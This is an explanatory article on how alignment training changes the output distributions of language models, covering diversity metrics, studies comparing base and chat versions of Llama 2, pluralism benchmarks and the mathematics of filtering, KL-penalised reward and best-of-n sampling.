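# How suppressing irrelevant and unhelpful responses changes the output distribution of language models

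## Output distributions before and after alignment

Developers first train a large language model to predict how documents continue, which produces a base model. They then train it further to act as a helpful assistant, which produces an aligned model. This second step changes the model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to a given prompt. Irrelevant, malformed and useless responses become rare, and the responses users see become better, longer and more similar. Researchers disagree about how much of this increase in similarity comes from removing bad responses and how much from losing good ones. They disagree partly about how to measure the change, because nobody can inspect the whole distribution.

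### From tokens to whole responses

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the response. With that token in place it does the same for the second, and so on until a special token ends the text. The probability of a whole response y with n tokens is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

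A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give a response with probability 0.09. This product shrinks quickly with length, and a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Any particular long answer is therefore very improbable, even from a model that nearly always answers well, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all responses of a given kind.

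A program generates text by sampling one token at a time in proportion to these probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three tokens become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

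Experimenters often sample at a low temperature, which suppresses unlikely continuations even before alignment. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cut-off, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. They use 0.6 instead so that every model runs under the same settings. This makes the comparison fair, but the base model's measured output distribution is already somewhat narrower than that of the model as released.

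### A question put to a base model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the first phase of training as learning to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles, computer code and forum conversations. The text after a question may be an answer, but it may also be another question in a quiz, a second poster with the same complaint in a forum thread, or code in the source of a web page. A base model that produces any of these has made a reasonable prediction, even if the output doesn't help the person asking.

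The layout of the prompt shifts the odds a good deal. A document set out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant already turns a base model into a rudimentary assistant, as Anthropic points out. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used something plainer for their base models: a heading that marks the query, the question itself, and a heading that marks the answer. Their illustrative question was "What medicine should I take when I get a cold?" The five base-model responses that Lake and colleagues print on their poster run roughly as follows:

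1. It depends on the symptoms. Acetaminophen (Tylenol) or ibuprofen will do for most mild colds, and acetaminophen is probably the better choice for aches or fever.
2. A hot bath, plenty of fluids, and rest.
3. A block of JSON, a format for passing data between programs, with two records: paracetamol, two tablets four times a day, and Piriton, one tablet twice daily for three days.
4. A passage on how drugs are classified, which mentions along the way that acetaminophen is common for colds.
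5. A warning to avoid antibiotics unless the infection is bacterial, because overuse leads to resistance.

The aligned model gives one long response that lists five kinds of remedy (cold and cough medicines, pain relievers, antihistamines, saline sprays, decongestant drops) and five measures that need no medicine, including fluids and rest. It ends with a note that antibiotics do not work on viruses and advice to see a healthcare provider if symptoms persist or worsen. The response includes most of what a patient could use from the first, second and fifth base responses, and it omits the JSON. Lake and colleagues use this comparison to illustrate their thesis that the apparent loss of diversity is mostly the result of quality control and of gathering scattered information into one response. Five samples chosen for a figure cannot show how often this happens.

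The rejected JSON block names paracetamol, which is another name for acetaminophen, and Piriton, which is an antihistamine, and it gives doses. The aligned response recommends both kinds of drug, so the JSON's fault is its format. Whether a response is unwanted always depends on who is asking. Here that is a person with a cold, but someone writing a pharmacy database might have wanted the JSON.

Unwanted content can be divided into four types. Off-topic text does not concern the question, as when the model moves on to the next item of an imaginary quiz. Text in the wrong format may have the right content in a form the asker cannot use. A non-answer stays on the subject without answering; the passage on drug classification comes close. Thin or false answers respond to the question, but badly. Asked "Is Pluto a planet?", the base version of Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023,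 said no in one sentence and gave no reasons. Asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, it began with "No" but then contradicted itself by saying that the universe's entropy can only increase because the universe is an open system, a reason that gets the physics backwards.

Published scores do not exactly match these categories. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The factuality score covers false answers and the depth score covers shallow ones, but no score covers format. A separate label, "other", covers both unrelated text and non-answers.

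Refusing harmful requests is different from suppressing irrelevant or unhelpful responses, because harmlessness has been a separate target since 2021. Anthropic's first assistant paper named it that year alongside helpfulness and honesty, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

### Four ways to shift the distribution

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen example responses. Developers fine-tuned one version of Olmo 3, the open model family that Karouzos and colleagues study, on about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other language models.

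Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The same version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 200,000 such pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response gets a reward score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward can come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

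Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user places instructions and a few worked examples before the question, so that a helpful answer becomes the most likely continuation of the document. Using prompting to make a base model behave like an assistant is called in-context alignment.

### How to count responses

The standard measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when one response has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy is hard to picture, so ecologists measuring diversity take its exponential. This gives an effective number, which is how many equally likely responses would have the same entropy. Four responses with probability 0.25 each have an effective number of 4. If one has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the effective number drops to about 2.6, although all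 four are still possible. Ratios of effective numbers are also meaningful, because doubling the effective number corresponds to doubling the diversity.

A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over. Such a sum would also count "rest and drink fluids" and "drink fluids and rest" as different responses, even though they give the same advice. Researchers instead draw a handful of samples per prompt and compare them with each other. Three ways of doing this matter most here.

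The simplest measure is word-overlap self-similarity, which Lake and colleagues call Self-Sim. They draw five responses, delete very common words, reduce the rest to their stems and treat each response as a set of stems. For each pair of responses, they divide the number of shared stems by the number of distinct stems in the two responses combined, then average over all pairs. "Drink fluids and rest" and "rest and drink tea" share two stems out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. A higher score means less diversity.

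A word-based similarity score can misjudge meaning. "Take acetaminophen" and "use Tylenol" score 0, while "take antibiotics" and "do not take antibiotics" score 1, because "do" and "not" are on the usual lists of very common words that the score leaves out. The score also depends on length. Lake and colleagues report a similarity of 0.02 between the base model's one-line denial about Pluto and the aligned model's long answer, even though the denial's only two content words, "Pluto" and "planet", both occur in the long answer. The score is low only because the long answer has so many other words, so comparisons between short base responses and long aligned ones need caution. Lake and colleagues defend word-based measures because they correlate with human judgements of diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that such measures capture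 only surface variation.

Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses. If two of three responses are identical in meaning and the third is unrelated, the pair distances are 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.67.

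*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) shows that this average distance flattens out as diversity rises. Suppose a model gives 16 responses that divide evenly among unrelated meanings. The distance is 0.53 with two meanings, 0.80 with four and 0.93 with eight, so the last doubling adds only 0.13. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose diversity they controlled, and they advise against using this one. Its scores tracked the true order of diversity only about half as well on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and its performance depended on the embedding model. Their collections held 10,000 items each and the texts were single sentences, so their advice may not fully apply to 16 long answers to one question, but it is still a reason to use a second measure alongside the average.

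The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, carries the effective number over to meanings. It starts from the same table of pairwise similarities, divides every entry by the number of responses n, and computes the table's eigenvalues, a set of n numbers that summarise how many independent directions the responses span. For a suitable similarity function these are never negative and always sum to one, so they can stand in for probabilities:

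Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

In the earlier example of three responses, two identical and one unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is about 1.9 rather than 2 because the two meanings are not equally common. When the 16 responses have two, four or eight meanings, the score is 2, 4 or 8 respectively. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains most plainly that a collection with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples.

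The score can fairly be described as the "effective number of distinct meanings" if the similarities it uses reflect meaning well. If an embedding model gives "take antibiotics" and "do not take antibiotics" a cosine of 0.8 because both concern antibiotics, the pair scores about 1.4 instead of 2, even though the sentences give opposite advice. The score also cannot exceed the number of samples. In tests by Su and colleagues, it was better than mean embedding distance at measuring how many categories a collection spans, how evenly it covers them and how far apart they lie, but on real text none of the 21 measures met their standard for all three. Karouzos and colleagues compute the score and mean embedding distance from the same similarity table, so they warn that agreement between the two is expected and is not independent confirmation.

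All three measures also fail to distinguish useful variety from irrelevant text. A stray block of JSON shares few words with ordinary prose, so it lowers self-similarity just as a good new idea would. Friedman and Dieng therefore say their score should be used alongside a measure of quality.

### Variety across samples and variety within one

These measures compare one response with another, so they don't measure variety within a single response, such as the range of cold remedies in the aligned model's answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides terms for this difference. A model has distributional pluralism, relative to a population, if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. It has Overton pluralism if its response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science,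 the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and some astronomers still object. If a survey found that 70% of astronomers don't consider Pluto a planet and 30% do, a model with distributional pluralism, asked whether Pluto is a planet, would answer "no" in about 70 of 100 samples and "yes" in the other 30. A model with Overton pluralism would explain the definition and the objection to it in all 100. The second model's samples would be nearly interchangeable, with high self-similarity and a Vendi score close to 1, but a person who asked only once would learn about both positions. About three in ten people who asked the first model once would be told only that Pluto is a planet.

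Variety across samples is not enough for distributional pluralism either. A model that split evenly between "yes" and "no" would look more diverse than the 70–30 model but would misrepresent the astronomers. Lake and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean diverse information across samples, and do not compare their models with any population.

Neither kind of pluralism is always desirable. Sorensen and colleagues note that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers leads to false balance, where a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. It also needs data on how often people give each answer, which may not exist for many open-ended questions.

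## Which responses disappear and what takes their place

Lake and colleagues interpret the fall in diversity as a shift from variety across samples to variety within a single response. This is correct only if the responses that disappear were of little use and the long responses that replace them contain several views. Lake and colleagues tested both claims. They released the work in 2024 and published it in 2025, but all the models they studied date from 2023.

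### The models and the questions

Lake and colleagues mainly compare three versions of Llama 2 at its smallest size, seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The base model gets only the question, placed between two headings. The prompted model has the same parameters but gets a longer prompt, called URIAL, which puts instructions and three worked examples before the question. The chat model is Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own fine-tuned assistant. They also include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as an outside comparison.

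The questions come from two collections. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on contested topics, such as whether Pluto is a planet or whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A model can answer each with yes or no, though a good answer usually adds context and may be "it depends". LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, many from forums such as Reddit, that ask for advice, suggestions or opinions. One asks who the greatest woman in history is. Lake and colleagues picked these 50 by hand and left out coding, rewriting and summarising tasks, which have a narrower range of good answers. Varied answers are useful for both sets of questions, so a harmful loss of variety should show up in the answers.

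For each question they drew five responses per model at a temperature of 0.5 and cut off any response at 768 tokens. The low temperature makes the base model's responses less erratic than they would be at 1. The cut-off probably shortened many of the chat model's answers, which averaged 552 words on LIMA-OE. The limit is near 580 words, since an English token is roughly three-quarters of a word.

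The table gives three of GPT-4's five quality ratings, along with word-overlap self-similarity and average length:

| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Self-similarity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 37 |
| | Llama 2 prompted | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.18 | 0.23 | 203 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 4.26 | 4.48 | 0.36 | 412 |
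| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 4.65 | 3.08 | 0.45 | 98 |
| LIMA-OE | Llama 2 base | 3.08 | 3.43 | 2.36 | 0.11 | 149 |
| | Llama 2 prompted | 4.34 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.24 | 261 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 4.94 | 4.62 | 4.72 | 0.34 | 552 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.90 | 4.92 | 4.48 | 0.36 | 355 |

The chat model is both more helpful and more self-similar than the base model. On ConflictingQA, prompting produces about 70% of the gain in helpfulness but only about a third of the rise in self-similarity. On LIMA-OE, the shares are 68% and 57%. A good part of the improvement is therefore available without the full increase in self-similarity. Gaining the rest might still require giving up some variety, since no version in the table matches the chat model's helpfulness while keeping the prompted model's variety.

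The ratings depend on GPT-4's preferences. Lake and colleagues argue that the known biases of such judges, such as a reluctance to use the whole scale, do not matter when the judge ranks similar systems under one fixed procedure. They also read a small sample of GPT-4's ratings and mostly agreed with the ordering. A preference for long answers would not cancel out, because the chat model's answers on ConflictingQA were eleven times as long as the base model's. However, GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as more helpful than the prompted model's, which were twice as long, so length alone did not determine the ratings.

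### What the chat model leaves out

Lake and colleagues tested whether the base model's responses contain anything useful that the chat model omits. They compared a reference response from Llama 2 Chat with five responses to the same question from the base model, then with five from the prompted model. They measured lexical coverage with the same word-overlap score they used for self-similarity, but computed it between responses from two different models. For semantic coverage, GPT-4 judged how much of the information in the base response was missing from the chat response. They instructed it to ignore relevance, helpfulness, fluency, factuality and tone, so a block of nonsense would count as new information. GPT-4 then rated the base response's helpfulness separately.

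Rating coverage and helpfulness separately makes it possible to check whether alignment suppressed good content. If it did, some base responses would be both new and helpful. Lake and colleagues plotted the two ratings against each other for LIMA-OE and found few such responses. Responses with low coverage tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones tended to repeat what the chat model had already given. The prompted model's responses were better than the plain base model's and better covered by the chat model's. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model "does not lose much high-quality information".

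That conclusion is weakened by the fact that GPT-4 rates whole responses in the paper, although the poster by Lake and colleagues describes the plot's horizontal axis as the helpfulness of "pieces of information". For example, a base response to the question about colds might ramble for three sentences about drug names and then recommend honey for a cough, which the chat response never mentions. GPT-4 would probably rate that response as unhelpful, so it would be counted as a harmless omission even though its one useful sentence is missing from the chat response. Similarly, a good response that mostly repeats the chat model but adds one new idea would be counted as covered. Splitting each response into separate claims and rating those would catch both cases.

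The test also has little power to detect rare responses. Suppose that for every question the base model gives one excellent, unusual answer 1% of the time. Five samples per question would include that answer for about one question in twenty. With 50 questions, the plot would contain two or three such answers among about 250 points, too few to show a pattern. There is good evidence that the chat model keeps the base model's common useful content, but much weaker evidence about whether it keeps the unusual good answers in the tail of the distribution.

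The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 is itself an aligned model and is used to judge whether content missing from another aligned model's answer would have been useful. If aligned models treat the same narrow range of content as helpful, GPT-4 would tend to rate anything outside that range lower. Earlier work found that GPT-4's ratings with this prompt agree well with human preferences in similar settings, which reduces this concern. But people's preferences among ordinary answers may not be a good guide to the value of unusual ones.

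### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

Lake and colleagues used ConflictingQA again for the stance test. GPT-4 sorted each response into one of four classes: "yes", "no", "both" for a response that gives information from each side, and "other" for one that is off-topic or doesn't answer. Most of the base model's responses were "yes" or "no", and relatively few were "both". The share of "both" responses was much larger in the aligned versions.

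Lake and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much the five responses to each question varied in stance. With five responses and four classes, entropy can take only six values. Five responses labelled "both" give an effective number of 1 stance, four "yes" and one "no" give 1.65, and three "yes" and two "no" give 1.96. The chat model was far more consistent than the base model on this measure, and the prompt also made the base model more consistent. They accept that this is a real loss of distributional pluralism, but claim that the reader of a single response gets more in exchange.

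The stance results show that most of the base model's responses on ConflictingQA took a side, although the JSON block in the example about colds might suggest that it produces mostly junk. On these questions, alignment mainly removed short, one-sided verdicts. The one-line denial about Pluto, for instance, is correct, relevant and clear. Its disappearance is quality control if an acceptable response must give reasons, but a loss if a correct answer is enough. The measured loss of acceptable responses therefore depends on how strict the quality test is.

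Some of the base model's variety in stance comes from responses that don't answer the question. Three "yes" and two "other" responses have the same entropy as three "yes" and two "no", although the first set contains only one opinion. Lake and colleagues did not recompute the entropy without the "other" class, so the fall in entropy combines the removal of non-answers with the merging of "yes" and "no" into "both".

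"Both" isn't always the better answer, either. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore factuality when it assigned stances, so a response that presents two sides on dinosaurs on Noah's Ark counts towards pluralism just as one on a real scientific dispute does. The threshold for the label is also low. The chat model's answer on Pluto sides firmly with the astronomers' union and then mentions that some astronomers disagree, which may be enough for "both". Such a remark fits in a 400-word response but usually not in a 37-word one.

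### How much is length alone

Length could produce much of this pattern by itself, because long texts on one subject share more words even when nothing else makes them alike. Suppose that a question has a pool of relevant words and that each response uses a random fraction q of them. Two independent responses will share q² of the pool and together use 2q − q² of it, so their expected overlap is about

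q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

In this toy model, self-similarity is 0.05 at q = 0.1, 0.18 at q = 0.3 and 0.33 at q = 0.5. It increases sixfold only because the responses get longer, since the choice of content has not narrowed. Real responses are not random draws from a pool, but greater length also raises their self-similarity, and Lake and colleagues do not correct for this.

Their fuller results include the same comparison on a second model family, Mistral, which allows a rough check on whether length explains the differences in self-similarity. On ConflictingQA, the Mistral base model averaged 103 words with a self-similarity of 0.17, while GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 98 words and scored 0.45. With the URIAL prompt, the Mistral base model averaged 186 words and scored 0.24, while the fine-tuned Mistral Instruct averaged 178 words and scored 0.35. The fine-tuned models' responses were much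 more alike than base-model responses of nearly equal length, so length cannot explain these gaps.

This supports the view that alignment really changes the distribution, but it weakens the case that the lost variety has moved inside the response. Combining several answers in one response takes space. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest self-similarity of any model on ConflictingQA, but its 98-word answers were not especially comprehensive and had slightly less depth than the prompted Llama's. The study doesn't include OpenAI's base model, so we can't tell how much variety GPT-3.5 Turbo started with. Lake and colleagues also report stances only for the Llama models. For Mistral, which does have a base version for comparison, self-similarity doubled while length grew by less than three-quarters.

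Some of the remaining similarity may come from stock phrases. Fine-tuned assistants tend to use them to open, hedge and sign off, which raises the word overlap between responses even when the advice differs.

Length also affects the coverage test's two measures, in opposite directions. Lexical coverage is low for any short base response, such as the denial about Pluto. Since GPT-4 often rates short responses as unhelpful, length alone would make low coverage and low helpfulness appear together in the plot. Semantic coverage avoids this problem, but it tends to be higher when the reference is long. A 550-word answer to a request for advice will include most of the obvious suggestions, whatever happened during training.

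Total word counts give some idea of how much the chat model's coverage could be due to length. On ConflictingQA, its single answer is more than twice as long as all five base responses combined, so it could include everything in them. On LIMA-OE, where Lake and colleagues ran the coverage test, the five base responses total about 745 words and the chat model's answer has 552. The chat model must have left out or condensed some content there, which makes the result more impressive than it would have been on ConflictingQA. A direct control would be to ask the chat model for 150-word answers, matching the base model's average length on LIMA-OE, and measure how much useful content they still cover. Lake and colleagues report no such control.

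### Whether people find their own view in the response

A "both" label shows that a model judge found two sides in the text, but not that people who hold those views would recognise them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked such people directly. They consider Lake and colleagues' yes-or-no questions too simple for a benchmark, and instead used 60 questions with many possible positions. Fifteen were on political topics such as gun control and health care, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether family should always stick together.

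The 1,208 participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, they wrote a short opinion, then read responses from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective. They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten opinions written by other people.

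A clustering program identifies viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike, and it chooses the number of groups separately for each question. A model's response covers a group if the group's members rate it at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. Coverage on a question is the fraction of groups covered, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions. A weighted version counts people instead of groups.

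Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a question about carbon emissions to illustrate how far the unweighted and weighted scores can diverge. Of 60 participants, 49 wanted strict rules, 8 wanted companies to be free to emit, and 3 wanted regulation balanced against the economy. OpenAI's o4-mini gave an answer favoring strict rules, which satisfied only the group of 49, so it scored 1/3 (0.33) unweighted and 49/60 (0.82) weighted. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave an answer favoring a balanced approach, which satisfied only the group of 3, so it also scored 0.33 unweighted but only 3/60 (0.05) weighted.

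Poole-Dayan and colleagues report average scores of 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1 across all 60 questions. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.17, so these models usually reach more than one viewpoint. This gives some support to the idea that a single aligned response contains several views, but the scores are still far from covering the full range. The score rises to 0.69 if a group counts as covered when any of the eight models satisfied it, so a reader of all eight responses would find many views that each single response left out.

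The weighted results are less favorable. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score a response would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. On gun control, seven of the eight failed to satisfy any of the six groups. Combining views in one response can evidently leave every group dissatisfied. A response that gives each position a sentence may still leave out people's reasons for holding it.

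These scores do not directly refute Lake and colleagues, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models. A base model that answered each question in 37 words might well score lower, which would mean that alignment had increased coverage but left it incomplete. The benchmark measures how much of the range a single response covers after alignment, not how much of the rest the same model could have produced before.

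The clustering can also create groups of a single person, which lowers the unweighted score. On a question about gay conversion therapy, it found 13 groups, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied two, for an unweighted coverage of 0.15. Those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The other eleven contained about eleven people, so the low score comes almost entirely from missing views held by one participant each. On whether Russia is an ally, the same model satisfied four of eight groups and scored 0.50, but those four groups made up 7% of participants, or about four people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition of a reasonable answer from Sorensen and colleagues that requires either suggestive evidence or the agreement of a substantial part of the population, and one person is hardly a substantial part. Tiny groups also pass the threshold easily, since one person's rating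 of 4 is enough. Because any of the eight models can earn that rating, this inflates the pooled score of 0.69.

For these reasons the weighted score is probably the better guide. Its average across the eight models is 0.48, so on a typical question about half of the people belong to a group that feels mostly represented.

The threshold is also demanding, and a softer criterion gives a much higher figure. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined clinical decisions and counted a value as covered if the model mentioned it at all. Average coverage, weighted by physicians' preferences, was 0.85. Medical choices differ from political ones, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap fits the explanation that models mention most of the relevant considerations and develop few of them enough to satisfy the people who care about them. The "both" label in the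 stance test also requires only a mention, so the high share of "both" responses is consistent with the low OvertonScores.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any such score also depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible and how the researchers handled disagreement among those judges. It adds that validity should be checked as well as coverage, because a response can cover many views without being well grounded. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, the range of views comes from English-speaking Americans, and no step tests whether a popular view is true.

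Newer models do not consistently do better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how the participants would have rated three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, near the top of the list, while Gemini 3 Pro came last of the eleven models with 0.19. The predictions are usually close to the human scores, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were 0.10 too high, which is large compared with the differences between most models. The rankings also depend on the questions. o4-mini came first on the political questions by the human ratings, but second from last on the questions about values and everyday life.

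The variety in a response also depends on what the user has disclosed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form answers to a question into separate claims and checks how many a model's response includes. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt included the user's own belief. Users may therefore get the broad answer that Lake and colleagues describe when they ask an open question, but a narrower one when they state an opinion first.

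## What removal does to the shape of a distribution

Lake and colleagues found that diversity fell with the same change that removed off-topic and useless text. The removal itself explains part of that fall, because deleting responses usually reduces the spread of a distribution even if the remaining ones keep their variety.

Suppose a base model has 14 possible responses to a question. Four are useful, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The other ten are useless and have a probability of 0.05 each. The useful responses therefore have half of the probability, and the effective number of responses is 12.0.

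### Deleting the useless responses

The simplest quality control is a filter that deletes the ten useless responses and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The useful answers now have probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the effective number falls from 12.0 to 3.6. By this measure the model has lost 70% of its diversity, but all the useful answers remain, and the first is still four times as likely as the fourth.

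An identity shows where the loss comes from. If a is the total probability of the useful responses, the entropy of the whole distribution is

H = h(a) + a H(useful) + (1 − a) H(useless)

Here h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) is the entropy of the useful/useless split, and H(useful) and H(useless) are the entropies within each group after rescaling. With natural logarithms, the three terms in the example are 0.69, 0.64 and 1.15, for a total of 2.48. The filter removes the first and last terms and gives the middle one full weight, leaving H(useful) = 1.28. About three-quarters of the base model's entropy came from the useless responses and from the uncertainty over whether a response would be useful.

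Filtering can also raise the entropy. Suppose another base model gives the same stock non-answer 80% of the time and divides the other 20% among the four useful answers in the same proportions. Filtering raises its effective number from 2.1 to 3.6. The effect of removal therefore depends on how varied the useless text was. If a base model's useless text includes quizzes, forum threads and web code, it is very varied, so filtering would probably lower the entropy a lot.

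The filter also has a claim to be the gentlest way of removing bad responses. The usual measure of how far a new distribution p has moved from the base distribution p₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example it is log 2, or 0.69, because filtering exactly doubles the probability of every surviving response. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that, of all distributions that assign no probability to wrong answers, the filtered distribution is the closest to the base model by this measure. They propose this distribution as the ideal target for training on problems with checkable answers.

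### Why average distance falls too

Mean pairwise distance behaves in a similar way. Two independent samples are both useful with probability a², both useless with probability (1 − a)², and one of each otherwise. The mean distance between them is therefore

a² D(useful, useful) + 2a(1 − a) D(useful, useless) + (1 − a)² D(useless, useless)

where each D is the average distance between two samples of the kinds named, and a repeated response counts as distance zero.

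Suppose that two different useful answers are 0.4 apart, since they address the same question, and that every other pair of different responses is 0.8 apart. Repeats lower D(useful, useful) to 0.28 and D(useless, useless) to 0.72. With a = 0.5, pairs of useful answers contribute 0.07 to the mean distance, mixed pairs contribute 0.40, and pairs of useless answers contribute 0.18, for a total of 0.65. Most of that distance comes from the mixed pairs, which filtering removes. The mean then falls to 0.28, although the useful answers are as far apart as before.

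Word-overlap self-similarity is also an average over pairs, so it can be split in the same way. The rise in self-similarity that Lake and colleagues report therefore combines a change in the share of useful responses with any change in how alike the useful ones are. Separating the two requires sorting the responses by usefulness, then comparing only the useful ones.

### Reward with a penalty for moving

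Reinforcement learning does not usually delete anything. In its standard form, training looks for the distribution p that maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − b KL(p‖p₀)

R(y) is the reward for response y, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible p has an exact formula, called the exponential tilt:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/b) / Z

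Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give it in full. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives R(y) = b log [p*(y)/p₀(y)] + b log Z. Putting this into J makes p₀ cancel and leaves

J(p) = b log Z − b KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals p*, so the maximum is at p*.

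If the four useful answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, every useless response has a reward of 0, and b = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the first answer's probability by e¹⁰, the second's by e⁹ and so on, then rescales. The useful answers then have probabilities of about 0.74, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01, and the ten useless responses together have less than 0.0001. The effective number is 2.1, compared with 3.6 for the filter. The extra loss here comes from narrowing among the useful answers.

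On the objective J, the base model scores 0.45, the filter 0.83 and the tilt 0.87. The tilt scores higher than the filter because rewards differ among the useful answers as well as between useful and useless ones, and the gain from favouring the first answer outweighs the slight increase in divergence.

The penalty strength controls both effects at once:

| b | Four useful answers | All useless responses | Effective number, all | Effective number, useful only |
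|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, 0.21, 0.13, 0.06 | 0.29 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.51, 0.27, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | over 0.9999, rest almost nothing | about 10⁻⁴³ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At b = 0.3, the tilt removes nine-tenths of the useless probability and reduces variety among the useful answers fairly little. It does both because the reward gap between the worst useful answer and the useless ones (0.7) is large compared with b, while the gaps between neighbouring useful answers (0.1) are small. If the reward separated useful from useless answers less sharply, no value of b would do both.

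A yes/no reward avoids the trade-off. If every useful answer gets 1 and every useless one gets 0, the tilt multiplies all four useful probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that this version of the tilt approaches the filter as b approaches zero. In the ideal optimum, then, narrowing among acceptable responses comes entirely from differences in their rewards. A program that checks code gives all working solutions the same score, but a model that predicts human preferences almost never scores two good answers equally.

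### Keeping the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training of the base model itself, although Meta used best-of-n outputs as examples for fine-tuning Llama 2. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact probabilities. Let F(y) be the probability that one base sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n samples must score no higher than y, and at least one must match it, so

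p(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This assumes that no two responses have the same reward. The ten useless responses tie in the example, but the formula still works for their total.

With n = 4, the first useful answer is selected whenever it is among the four samples, so its probability is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The second has probability 0.8⁴ − 0.65⁴ = 0.23, and the other two have 0.09 and 0.03. A useless response is selected only if all four samples are useless, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06.

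| Distribution | Four useful answers | All useless responses | Effective number, all | Effective number, useful only | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.50 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
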